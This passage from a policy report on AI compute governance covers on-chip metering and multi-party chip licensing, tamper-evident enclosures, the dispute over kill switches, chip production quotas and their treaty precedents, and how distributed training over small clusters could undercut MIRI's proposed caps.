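| Counters already on the H100 | Lowest cost | Weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging |
| Thousands of small security circuits | An owner would have to defeat most of them | No sealed boundary around them |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Easier to protect physically | Single point of failure, with an unknown effect on the chip's speed |

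Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements.

FlexHEG would still need inspectors. David Dalrymple, who came up with the idea, originally wanted chips that enforced agreed rules without reporting to any authority. He and his co-authors later concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody could justify that much trust in untested hardware, so inspectors would have to examine some devices and would need a register of who owned the chips and where they were.

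### Permits that several governments sign

If one government held the only key, it could license its own chips and refuse everyone else's. A chip could instead require signatures from several parties, as in Buterin's emergency switch. The number of signatures required determines who can stop the chips. Suppose five governments hold keys. If a licence needs all five signatures, any one government can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, all five must refuse. If it needs three, any three governments can keep the chips running, and any three can stop them.

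The same method could apply to individual training runs, which would start only after every required party had signed. Ansari rates this as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it isn't clear who would choose the signatories or what should happen if one failed to respond.

A government could prove that it had issued a licence by showing it, but it would be harder to prove that it had not secretly issued one. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require evidence from every device that held the government's key.

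Petrie and colleagues also suggest limiting the signatories' power with a basic mode for chips whose licences have lapsed. In this mode, chips could still work in small clusters or run models that the authorities had already approved as safe. But if somebody found a flaw in this mode, the authorities couldn't fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### Adding up a training run

Suppose a regulator tries to enforce MIRI's ceiling by giving each chip an allowance of 2 × 10^21 FLOP. At the average speed of Meta's H100s, that is about 58 days of work. A developer then uses 1,000 chips to train one model:

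1,000 × 2 × 10^21 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Every meter is accurate and every chip stays within its allowance, but the run is twice as large as the ceiling permits.

Halving the allowance would solve the problem for 1,000 chips but not for 2,000. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the regulator would have to limit each one to 10^19 FLOP, which an H100 uses up in seven hours. The regulator also couldn't renew the allowance without letting the run continue. With such a small allowance and no renewal, the chips would be useless for ordinary work, including running finished models.

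The readings alone don't show what the chips were doing, either. The totals would be the same if each of the 1,000 chips had spent the 58 days running a different finished model. A cap on training runs therefore needs a way to tell which operations contributed to training the same model.

A verifier could link the records by having the developer declare every job it had run, then checking that the jobs added up to the chips' total capacity and that none exceeded the limit. Petrie and Aarne warn that ordinary bookkeeping might not expose a false declaration. A developer could describe part of a large run as inference, or present one run as several unrelated ones.

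Under one proposal, each chip's guarantee processor helps keep a joint record of the operations chips perform. The processor starts its chip's count at zero when the chip is switched on. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every chip that could have contributed to the data and how many operations each had performed. The receiving chip's processor adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed.

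The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

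In the example with 1,000 chips, ordinary training would keep the logs almost identical, because the chips would exchange gradients at every step. The combined total would reach 10^24 FLOP after 29 days, when each chip had used half its allowance, and the processors could then stop the run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

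The log gives an upper limit on the compute behind a result, because it includes everything a contributing chip has done since it was switched on, even unrelated work. But if a model makes many attempts at writing training data and passes on only the successful ones, the log may leave out the compute used for the failures.

Data from outside the system is a bigger problem, because a developer could return a partly trained model to the chips as supposedly new data and restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne would either require auditors to vouch for large amounts of incoming data or hold the data back for months. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by reimporting the model.

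Regulators also couldn't tell from the log whether a developer planned to combine several separately trained models into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest that regulators look for many similar runs happening at once.

### When the owner has the chip

Outside the chip, the authority's secret keys most need protection, because a thief could use them to issue unlimited licences. Petrie would divide control of the keys among several parties and use different keys for different batches of chips. On the chip, the owner must not be able to change the counter, the clock or the rules. The owner must also be unable to copy the key that proves the chip's identity, because anyone with a copy could sign false records.

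All of this is much harder when the user physically possesses the chips. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company never touches them, but a company or state with its own data centre can work on its chips in private for as long as it likes and can accept losing a few.

Manufacturers have used secure enclosures for decades to protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report in 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under the US federal standard, and nobody had publicly broken into them. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best enclosures, although they can't estimate the cost per device. AI chips are also harder to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200.

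A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion and wipes the chip's keys or permanently disables the chip before the owner can get around the rules. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to leave signs of an intrusion that inspectors can find later.

Ansari argues that AI agreements should rely on tamper evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in nuclear inspections, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break. Petrie and Aarne would also develop tamper evidence first, because it probably doesn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, and data centres could use seals and the cameras they already have. A state might defeat one seal unnoticed, but it would struggle to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed. A big training run needs thousands of chips, so tamper evidence may be enough to expose a secret run.

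Tamper evidence does little to stop a state that no longer cares whether inspectors notice. Petrie and Aarne say that a binding promise about how chips will work in the future requires tamper response. Without it, a state could openly break a metered cap, just as it could openly break MIRI's cap.

### How long development would take

MIRI's figure of two to five years for tamper-resistant mechanisms comes from a 2024 publication by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Ansari cites the same researchers' estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, not counting the time to replace older chips.

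Petrie and Aarne give a similar estimate for hardware built into chips. They allow one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the wave of data-centre construction planned for the second half of the decade.

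A retrofit could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think an independent project could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million, and that data centres might install it within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. They favour building the guarantee processor into the network card, which handles traffic between a chip and the wider data-centre network. Operators can replace the card without changing the chip, but the system would still need substantial cooperation from chip designers or data-centre operators.

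Some of the parts a chip would need to count its operations and stop at a limit already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, and the H100 can already prove which approved software it is running. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani showed how a chip could slow itself down, but only in simulation. Ansari warns that developing these limits could take about as long as chip manufacturing remains concentrated in a few firms. If more countries learn to make advanced chips, there will be more manufacturers to persuade to include the limits.

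### The dispute over kill switches

Licensing would let someone switch off other people's chips, and both buyers and manufacturers object to that. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded that the company's chips contained no kill switches, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

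In Nvidia's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that chips should never have kill switches or backdoors. He calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and notes that medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems use Nvidia's chips. He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber accepts software that users control, but he compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

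Part of the statement is about secret features, so that part wouldn't apply to a published licensing system. A system limited to AI chips in data centres could also avoid affecting medical scanners. But Reber's warning about a single point of failure applies to any form of licensing. Petrie acknowledges that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again. He recommends keeping backups in different places and requiring several parties to approve each use of a key, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

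The main public reply, Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, agrees with Nvidia that chips shouldn't have kill switches. It supports a US bill that would require companies to check where their chips are, and the bill itself says it doesn't require kill switches. In November 2026 a congressman who co-sponsors the bill said Nvidia had privately told him that the location checks were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That doesn't suggest the company has changed its mind about remote shutdowns.

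Another US bill would allow shutdowns without changing the chips. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost at least $100 million to train, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026).

Chips that could report on their own use might help manufacturers sell to more countries. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments would have less reason to restrict exports if they could monitor what chips were doing. They add that governments would need to be extremely confident in the technology before relaxing existing controls.

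For buyers, the objection is mainly political. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets a foreign power disable their chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse" and would require several major states to approve every rule. They also describe a version that only verifies what chips have done and gives governments no new power to stop the chips. States might accept that version more easily, but it would leave governments to enforce the cap.

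## Does a cap on chips work like a production quota?

A production quota limits how many AI chips factories may make each year, while MIRI's 16-chip rule limits how many chips an owner may keep together without inspectors. Neither can replace the other. A quota is useful mainly because it slows the growth of the world's chip supply, which inspectors have to watch. It doesn't stop a developer from gathering enough existing chips for a banned training run.

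### The quota in MIRI's draft

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues is mostly about tracking. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factories that make its processor and high-bandwidth memory to a declared data centre. A factory would have to stop making AI chips for as long as inspectors couldn't track its output.

The article's last paragraph lets the agreement's governing council set a quota on total annual production that leaves room for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion" in approved uses. The quota is meant to prevent a stockpile that would help a state build superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement. The draft gives no figure. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block a quota.

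The draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but each equipment sale would need the council's consent. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves.

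Scher and colleagues also considered a ban on making any new AI chips, in case inspectors couldn't track them or prevent smuggling. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but people would lose the benefits of the new chips, and inspectors would still have to check that factories were making only other kinds of chip. They think such checks are feasible. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants, and the chips' large memory and specialised circuits make them easy to recognise.

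### How much a quota leaves in place

A developer can train on all the chips it owns, whatever year they were made. A quota restricts only new chips, so its effect depends on how the existing stock compares with annual output.

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total computing power sold to date has grown at the same rate, 60 per cent of it was sold in the past year, because the total a year ago was 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, of what it is now. Emberson found in an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would put the past year's share at 70 per cent.

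If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, delaying a quota by one year leaves 2.5 times as much capacity in place, and delaying it by three years leaves almost 16 times as much. The table shows what happens to supply after a quota begins. It sets supply on the first day at 1 and ignores chips that wear out.

| Years later | No quota | Output held at the previous year's level | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
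| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 98 | 4 | 1 |

Freezing output would greatly slow the growth in supply, but the supply would still quadruple over five years. MIRI's standard of replacing ageing chips would be much stricter, because so few chips are old. If every chip lasted five years, only about 1.5 per cent of today's capacity would go out of use in the first year, and a quota that only replaced it would start at about 3 per cent of the previous year's output. In the fifth year, 60 per cent of today's capacity would need replacing. Owners might also keep chips longer under a quota, since they often retire them now because better ones are available.

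Even a complete ban on chip production would not enforce MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per training run. A thousand H100s could exceed that ceiling in 12 days, so such a run would remain possible until the world had almost run out of chips. A quota can, however, limit the largest run a state could attempt if it seized every chip on its territory.

### Freezing the supply or scrapping it

The AI researcher David Krueger would get rid of the existing supply as well. He proposes that governments dismantle the whole supply chain, closing the factories that make the most advanced chips and removing the chips already in data centres. They could compensate the companies and pay owners who handed over unaccounted-for chips. They might also have to watch former industry workers to make sure they didn't restart production in secret. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones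 and laptops haven't improved much recently. He warns that the plan becomes less effective with time, as chips accumulate and more companies learn to make them.

Dismantling would solve the problem of old chips, but it would make any hidden ones more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would be 1 per cent of a world supply of 10 million. If governments had scrapped all the other chips, it would be the most powerful AI cluster on Earth.

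The idea of slowing AI by restricting chip factories is not new. In the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous author Gwern argued that regulating the factories worldwide could delay the simulation of human brains on computers. Gwern chose factories because they are expensive and vulnerable to action by states.

A less drastic option is to freeze the supply. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* suggests banning new compute and new chip factories while letting AI software improve slowly. It responds to Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In that scenario, the United States and China pause software progress in about 2030 but allow the supply of compute to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

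Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed, AI systems might improve one another in a rapid cycle known as an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates that the cycle would run about five times as fast with 10 times as much compute, and 25 times as fast with 100 times as much. With 10,000 times as much, it would run about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could finish in a day.

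Plan A tries to deter cheating by putting each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack. The economic loss would be immediate, and a government would have to destroy the chip factories too, or its rival could soon rebuild.

A freeze also has drawbacks. Improved software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought also thinks large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read, and large models need more compute. It still leans towards starting with a freeze, because governments could add chips later, but nobody would want to demolish valuable factories and data centres.

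### What the quota should count

A quota on the number of chips would allow more computing power as chips got faster. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack does about as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s. If manufacturers switched from H100s to those chips, a quota of a million chips would allow about 2.5 times as much computing power.

Article VI doesn't specify a unit for production limits. Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100-equivalents, which are based on the same measure of total processing performance as US export controls. A quota in that unit would stay equally strict as chips got faster, because a factory could make only half as many chips if each were twice as fast.

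But the score doesn't count memory, so a manufacturer could add more, as Nvidia did with the H200, without using more of its quota.

### Tradable quotas and consumer chips

If AI chips became scarce, developers might turn to hardware the quota didn't cover. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, notes that some gaming chips can handle demanding computing work and are largely exempt from export controls.

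Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, discusses its Plan A in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Nobody could gather that many in secret today, but under the plan, governments might have to step in if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level.

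They suggest cap-and-trade, in which governments fix the total and companies trade permits for shares of it. Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Governments could also combine the two by setting a quota for ordinary chips and no limit on redesigned ones. Alexander says that at current growth rates production wouldn't double until the mid-2030s, and he expects manufacturers to choose the redesign. Until then buyers might pay a tax, but they wouldn't need a licence. The redesign may be hard because training a model and running one use almost the same arithmetic.

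Plan A also uses tradable quotas on compute to limit growth to one doubling a year and pays the proceeds to citizens, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a market-based scheme for a different reason. They argue that the AI industry relies on ever more compute instead of efficiency, and that this has pushed out academics and small companies and increased environmental harm. A quota on chip production alone could make access worse. Scarcity would raise prices, and the richest developers could outbid everyone else. Halving world chip output might then leave the largest training runs as big as before.

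### How earlier limits fared

Scher and colleagues cite several treaties as precedents for their agreement, but most of them limited something other than production.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers. The signatories scrapped ships and built very few new battleships for more than a decade. But the treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, so the navies competed to build cruisers just under the maximum size of 10,000 tons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. A quota on AI chips could similarly lead companies to make more gaming cards if it left those cards out. It would also be harder to check than the treaty, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that outsiders can watch, while factories turn out millions of small chips a year.

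The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited an existing stock of weapons, allowing the United States and the Soviet Union to each deploy up to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and both sides cut their arsenals to the agreed levels. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander notes that START and its successor, New START, lasted for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the limits expired in 2026. He concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. But governments owned all the weapons that START covered, while private companies make and own most AI chips and would lose sales under a quota.

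The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 resembles a ceiling on the size of training runs more than it resembles a production quota. It limited each underground test to 150 kilotons but didn't limit the number of tests. Both countries said from 1976 that they would respect the limit, although the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists disagreed. They had to estimate the size of an explosion from its shock waves, which also depend on the local rock. Outsiders would have even less evidence of the size of a training run, which produces no shock waves.

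The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits each country's production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, much as a quota in H100-equivalents would weight chips by their speed. Scher and colleagues mention the protocol only because the United States amended its Clean Air Act to carry it out. The United States gave its manufacturers allowances they could trade.

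Countries have phased out almost 99 per cent of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Like a chip quota, the protocol left the existing supply in place, so old refrigerators and insulating foam went on leaking for decades. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. A developer that wants to train a large model has no substitute for AI chips, and air sampling wouldn't reveal a hidden chip factory.

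### The quota that the United States wrote

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which set quotas on AI chips for most of the world. The rule limited exports but not production, so Nvidia could still make as many chips as it liked.

The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced no national limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Between 2025 and 2027, each of the other countries, more than 100 in all, could import chips with a combined performance score of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could get twice as many. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards the limit, and approved companies could apply for separate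 allocations.

The rule counted processing performance, so faster chips would not have loosened it. It also would not have limited the size of models much. At the average speed of Meta's chips, 50,000 H100s could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in 22 days and match Grok 4's training run in less than ten months.

The quotas were never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries in the middle group. The limit on exports to China that followed in January 2026 rises with a manufacturer's American sales, so it is not a fixed quota.

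### Would a quota act in time?

Policies on chip factories can take years to have an effect. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and took more than four years to begin large-scale production there. A government that blocked a new factory today would barely change the supply of chips before the end of the decade. If dangerous AI arrives sooner, its developers will use chips that already exist or come from factories already under construction.

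That objection is weaker against a quota on factories that are already running, because the quota could cut output as soon as governments enforced it. At present growth rates, a year without new chips would leave the world with 40 per cent of the capacity it would otherwise have had. But even an immediate cut would be too late if the existing supply were enough to build a dangerous system.

If AI advances more slowly, the need for a quota depends on how far production could grow without one. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt found in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that shortages of skilled workers make it unlikely that manufacturing will provide more than 10^36 FLOP of cumulative capacity by 2034. That is enough for a trillion training runs at MIRI's ceiling, so a shortage of workers is no substitute for a quota.

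Advanced AI might speed up chipmaking only modestly. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that human-level AI would raise manufacturing growth rates by only 20 to 30 per cent. For advanced chips, growth would be 17 or 18 per cent a year instead of 14. The author, who has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip factories, calls this a guess based on experience. In Plan A, by contrast, the world's supply of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. If the lower estimate is closer, Forethought has less reason to fear a huge build-up of compute, and consumer hardware would take longer to reach the level at which Plan A would restrict it.

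The 14 per cent figure also shows why the choice of unit matters. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing by about 150 per cent a year, far faster than factories are expanding. Most of the increase must therefore come from better chips and from factories using more of their capacity for AI. A quota on how much silicon factories process would miss most of that growth.

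## Can many small clusters do the work of a large one?

Developers can already train one model on many small clusters connected by ordinary internet links, although this takes more chips than training in one place. This is the most common objection to limits on cluster size and networking. As of March 2026, the largest such run its developers knew of had used about half the compute that MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP allows, and about a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for a low ceiling that depends on keeping unmonitored clusters small, but so far a minor one for a ceiling near 10^27 FLOP, like Aguirre's.

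### Exchanging updates less often

In ordinary data parallelism, groups of chips exchange a full set of gradients at every step. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2025) calculates how long this would take over home internet connections. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, takes about 235,000 steps. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

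DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, skips most of these exchanges. It works in rounds:

- Every cluster starts with an identical copy of the model.
- Each cluster trains its copy on its own share of the text for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
- Each cluster subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get its update.
- The clusters average their updates and apply the result to the old model, which gives them a common starting point for the next round.

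Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reported that training split across eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training and used 500 times less communication. Their main model had only about 150 million parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, described the early results on models of up to 1.1 billion parameters as comparable to or better than those of ordinary training.

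One drawback of the method is that the copies diverge during a round. Two copies can each improve in a different way, and their average can be worse than either. Longer rounds and more copies make this more likely.

Google has kept developing DiLoCo, mainly so that a broken chip doesn't stop a whole run and so that older chips can work alongside newer ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which clusters no longer wait for each other. With eight clusters, this version matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These methods have commercial uses, so companies will probably keep improving them unless a treaty forbids the research.

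### Sending smaller updates

Clusters can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. They rounded each number to 2 bits and added a 12-bit address to show where it belonged. Uncompressed, every number would take 32 bits, so the saving was

(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146

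Each cluster stored most of what it had left out and added it to its next update, so that small changes eventually got through.

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges and compression reduces the size of each, so Scher and Thiergart could multiply a hundredfold saving from each to get a 10,000-fold saving. The estimate was rough because the evidence came from separate experiments. DiLoCo had worked on small models with 500 training steps between exchanges. Another method, CocktailSGD, had compressed updates 117-fold, but only while fine-tuning already trained models, which is easier to distribute than training from scratch. Nobody had shown that both savings could be achieved at once on a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

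Lidin and colleagues have since combined less frequent updates with compression on a model with 72 billion parameters. Their clusters exchanged updates every 30 steps, and the combination cut traffic about 4,400-fold relative to 32-bit gradients. Scher and Thiergart used 16-bit gradients as their baseline, which would make the reduction about 2,200-fold. The 10,000-fold reduction they allowed for is therefore four or five times what this run achieved.

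### The largest runs so far

The table shows four models that developers trained over the internet, with training compute calculated by the 6ND rule.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved clusters |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
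| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 clusters at a time, open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, open to anyone |

Covenant-72B did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent against 65.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison isn't controlled, because the two models were trained on different data. Better data could have hidden some loss in performance caused by the training method.

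They also report that communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, over links limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a compressed update for a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading updates from 19 other clusters at 500 Mb/s would take about ten minutes. Even if communication took that long, the chips would have spent roughly two-thirds of their time computing, so the method would still have been practical.

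Each Covenant participant had at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together are about as fast as 18 to 20 H100s. Under MIRI's rules, each of these clusters would have been large enough to require registration. The run shows the method works with about 17 clusters, but not that it works with clusters below MIRI's limit.

Pluralis-8B is closer to that case, because most of its contributors used consumer graphics cards. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model into seven groups of layers, and each contributor's card handled only one. At 16 bytes per parameter, the whole training state would take up about 138 gigabytes, and a seventh of it about 20. They compressed the intermediate results passed between groups by a factor of about 100. Over 40 days, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same amount of computing power, the system processed 63 per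 cent as many tokens as a normal H100 cluster, and the model's error stayed close to that of a version trained in one place.

A run of 10^24 FLOP would be 39 times as large. At the same pace, those 330 contributors would need more than four years to complete it. Completing it in 40 days would take about 13,000 contributors.

A few large sites are easier to connect than many small ones. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept more than 96 per cent of the speed it got from a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over sites thousands of kilometres apart. Inspectors would already be watching such large sites under MIRI's draft. But a rule that limited only the size of each data centre would do little to limit the size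 of training runs.

### How much efficiency is lost

Charles and colleagues measured how keeping separate copies affects prediction error by training models of seven sizes with up to eight copies each. The table compares their error with that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

| Model size | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | 0.7% higher | 2.0% higher | 3.9% higher |
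| 550 million | 0.2% higher | 0.7% higher | 1.7% higher |
| 2.4 billion | 0.1% lower | 0.3% higher | 1.1% higher |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues used this trend to predict results for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the predictions were accurate.

Small differences in error can represent a lot of compute. Sevilla estimates from the same data that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a normal one. That is a long extrapolation from eight copies, but it suggests that a developer with enough chips could make up for the loss.

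### The gap to the frontier

Sevilla concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet at frontier scale was probably feasible, but that the networks doing it were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest active network he found was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The largest completed runs had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

He estimated that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B, which was already in progress when he wrote, did little to close the gap. It was only about 1.7 times as large as Consilience, and the biggest frontier runs of 2026 are about 2,700 times as large as Covenant-72B, according to unofficial estimates.

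Sevilla looked at earlier projects to judge how far volunteer networks could grow. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network that fast could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's, in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. He inferred that training networks could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their size at the time.

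For a compute cap, how close distributed training runs come to the limit matters more than how far they fall short of Grok 4. Covenant-72B would have had to be only twice as large to break MIRI's limit, and a network as fast as Folding@home could break it in five days. A government could find and ban volunteer networks because they recruit in public, but a company or state that already owns chips wouldn't need to recruit.

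### The gap in the 16-chip rule

Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, examined what a well-funded developer could do with clusters small enough to avoid registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarised his work in April, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gave the full results in May.

MIRI's draft counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, so splitting a large training run across many small clusters would already be illegal under it. But the rule could be hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one set of 16 chips might be unable to show that it was part of a larger cluster.

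Rahman built a simulator from published experiments to estimate how much a distributed run would achieve:

equivalent compute = operations performed × η × χ

Here η is the share of the work that remains useful after the losses from distribution. Exchanging updates less often wastes 2 to 10 per cent of the work in the runs he modelled, and compression wastes about 1 per cent, but averaging many copies can waste from 10 to 85 per cent. The factor χ allows for models that are too small for the amount of compute because each cluster has limited memory.

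For example, 34 clusters could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. With η at 0.37, that is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. The model would have only 160 billion parameters, which gives a χ of about 0.63, so a well-proportioned model trained in one place could match it with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The next table gives Rahman's cheapest options for clusters no faster than 16 H100s, connected at 100 Mb/s.

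| Compute to match | Clusters | Hardware cost | After adjusting for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The top row matters most for MIRI's proposal and is the least speculative, because Covenant-72B was nearly as large as the model in that row and was trained on more clusters. Under MIRI's assumptions about speed, ten clusters of 16 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 73 days. A single cluster would need two years. The model would be somewhat worse than one trained in a single place, but the ceiling limits the number of operations regardless of the model's quality.

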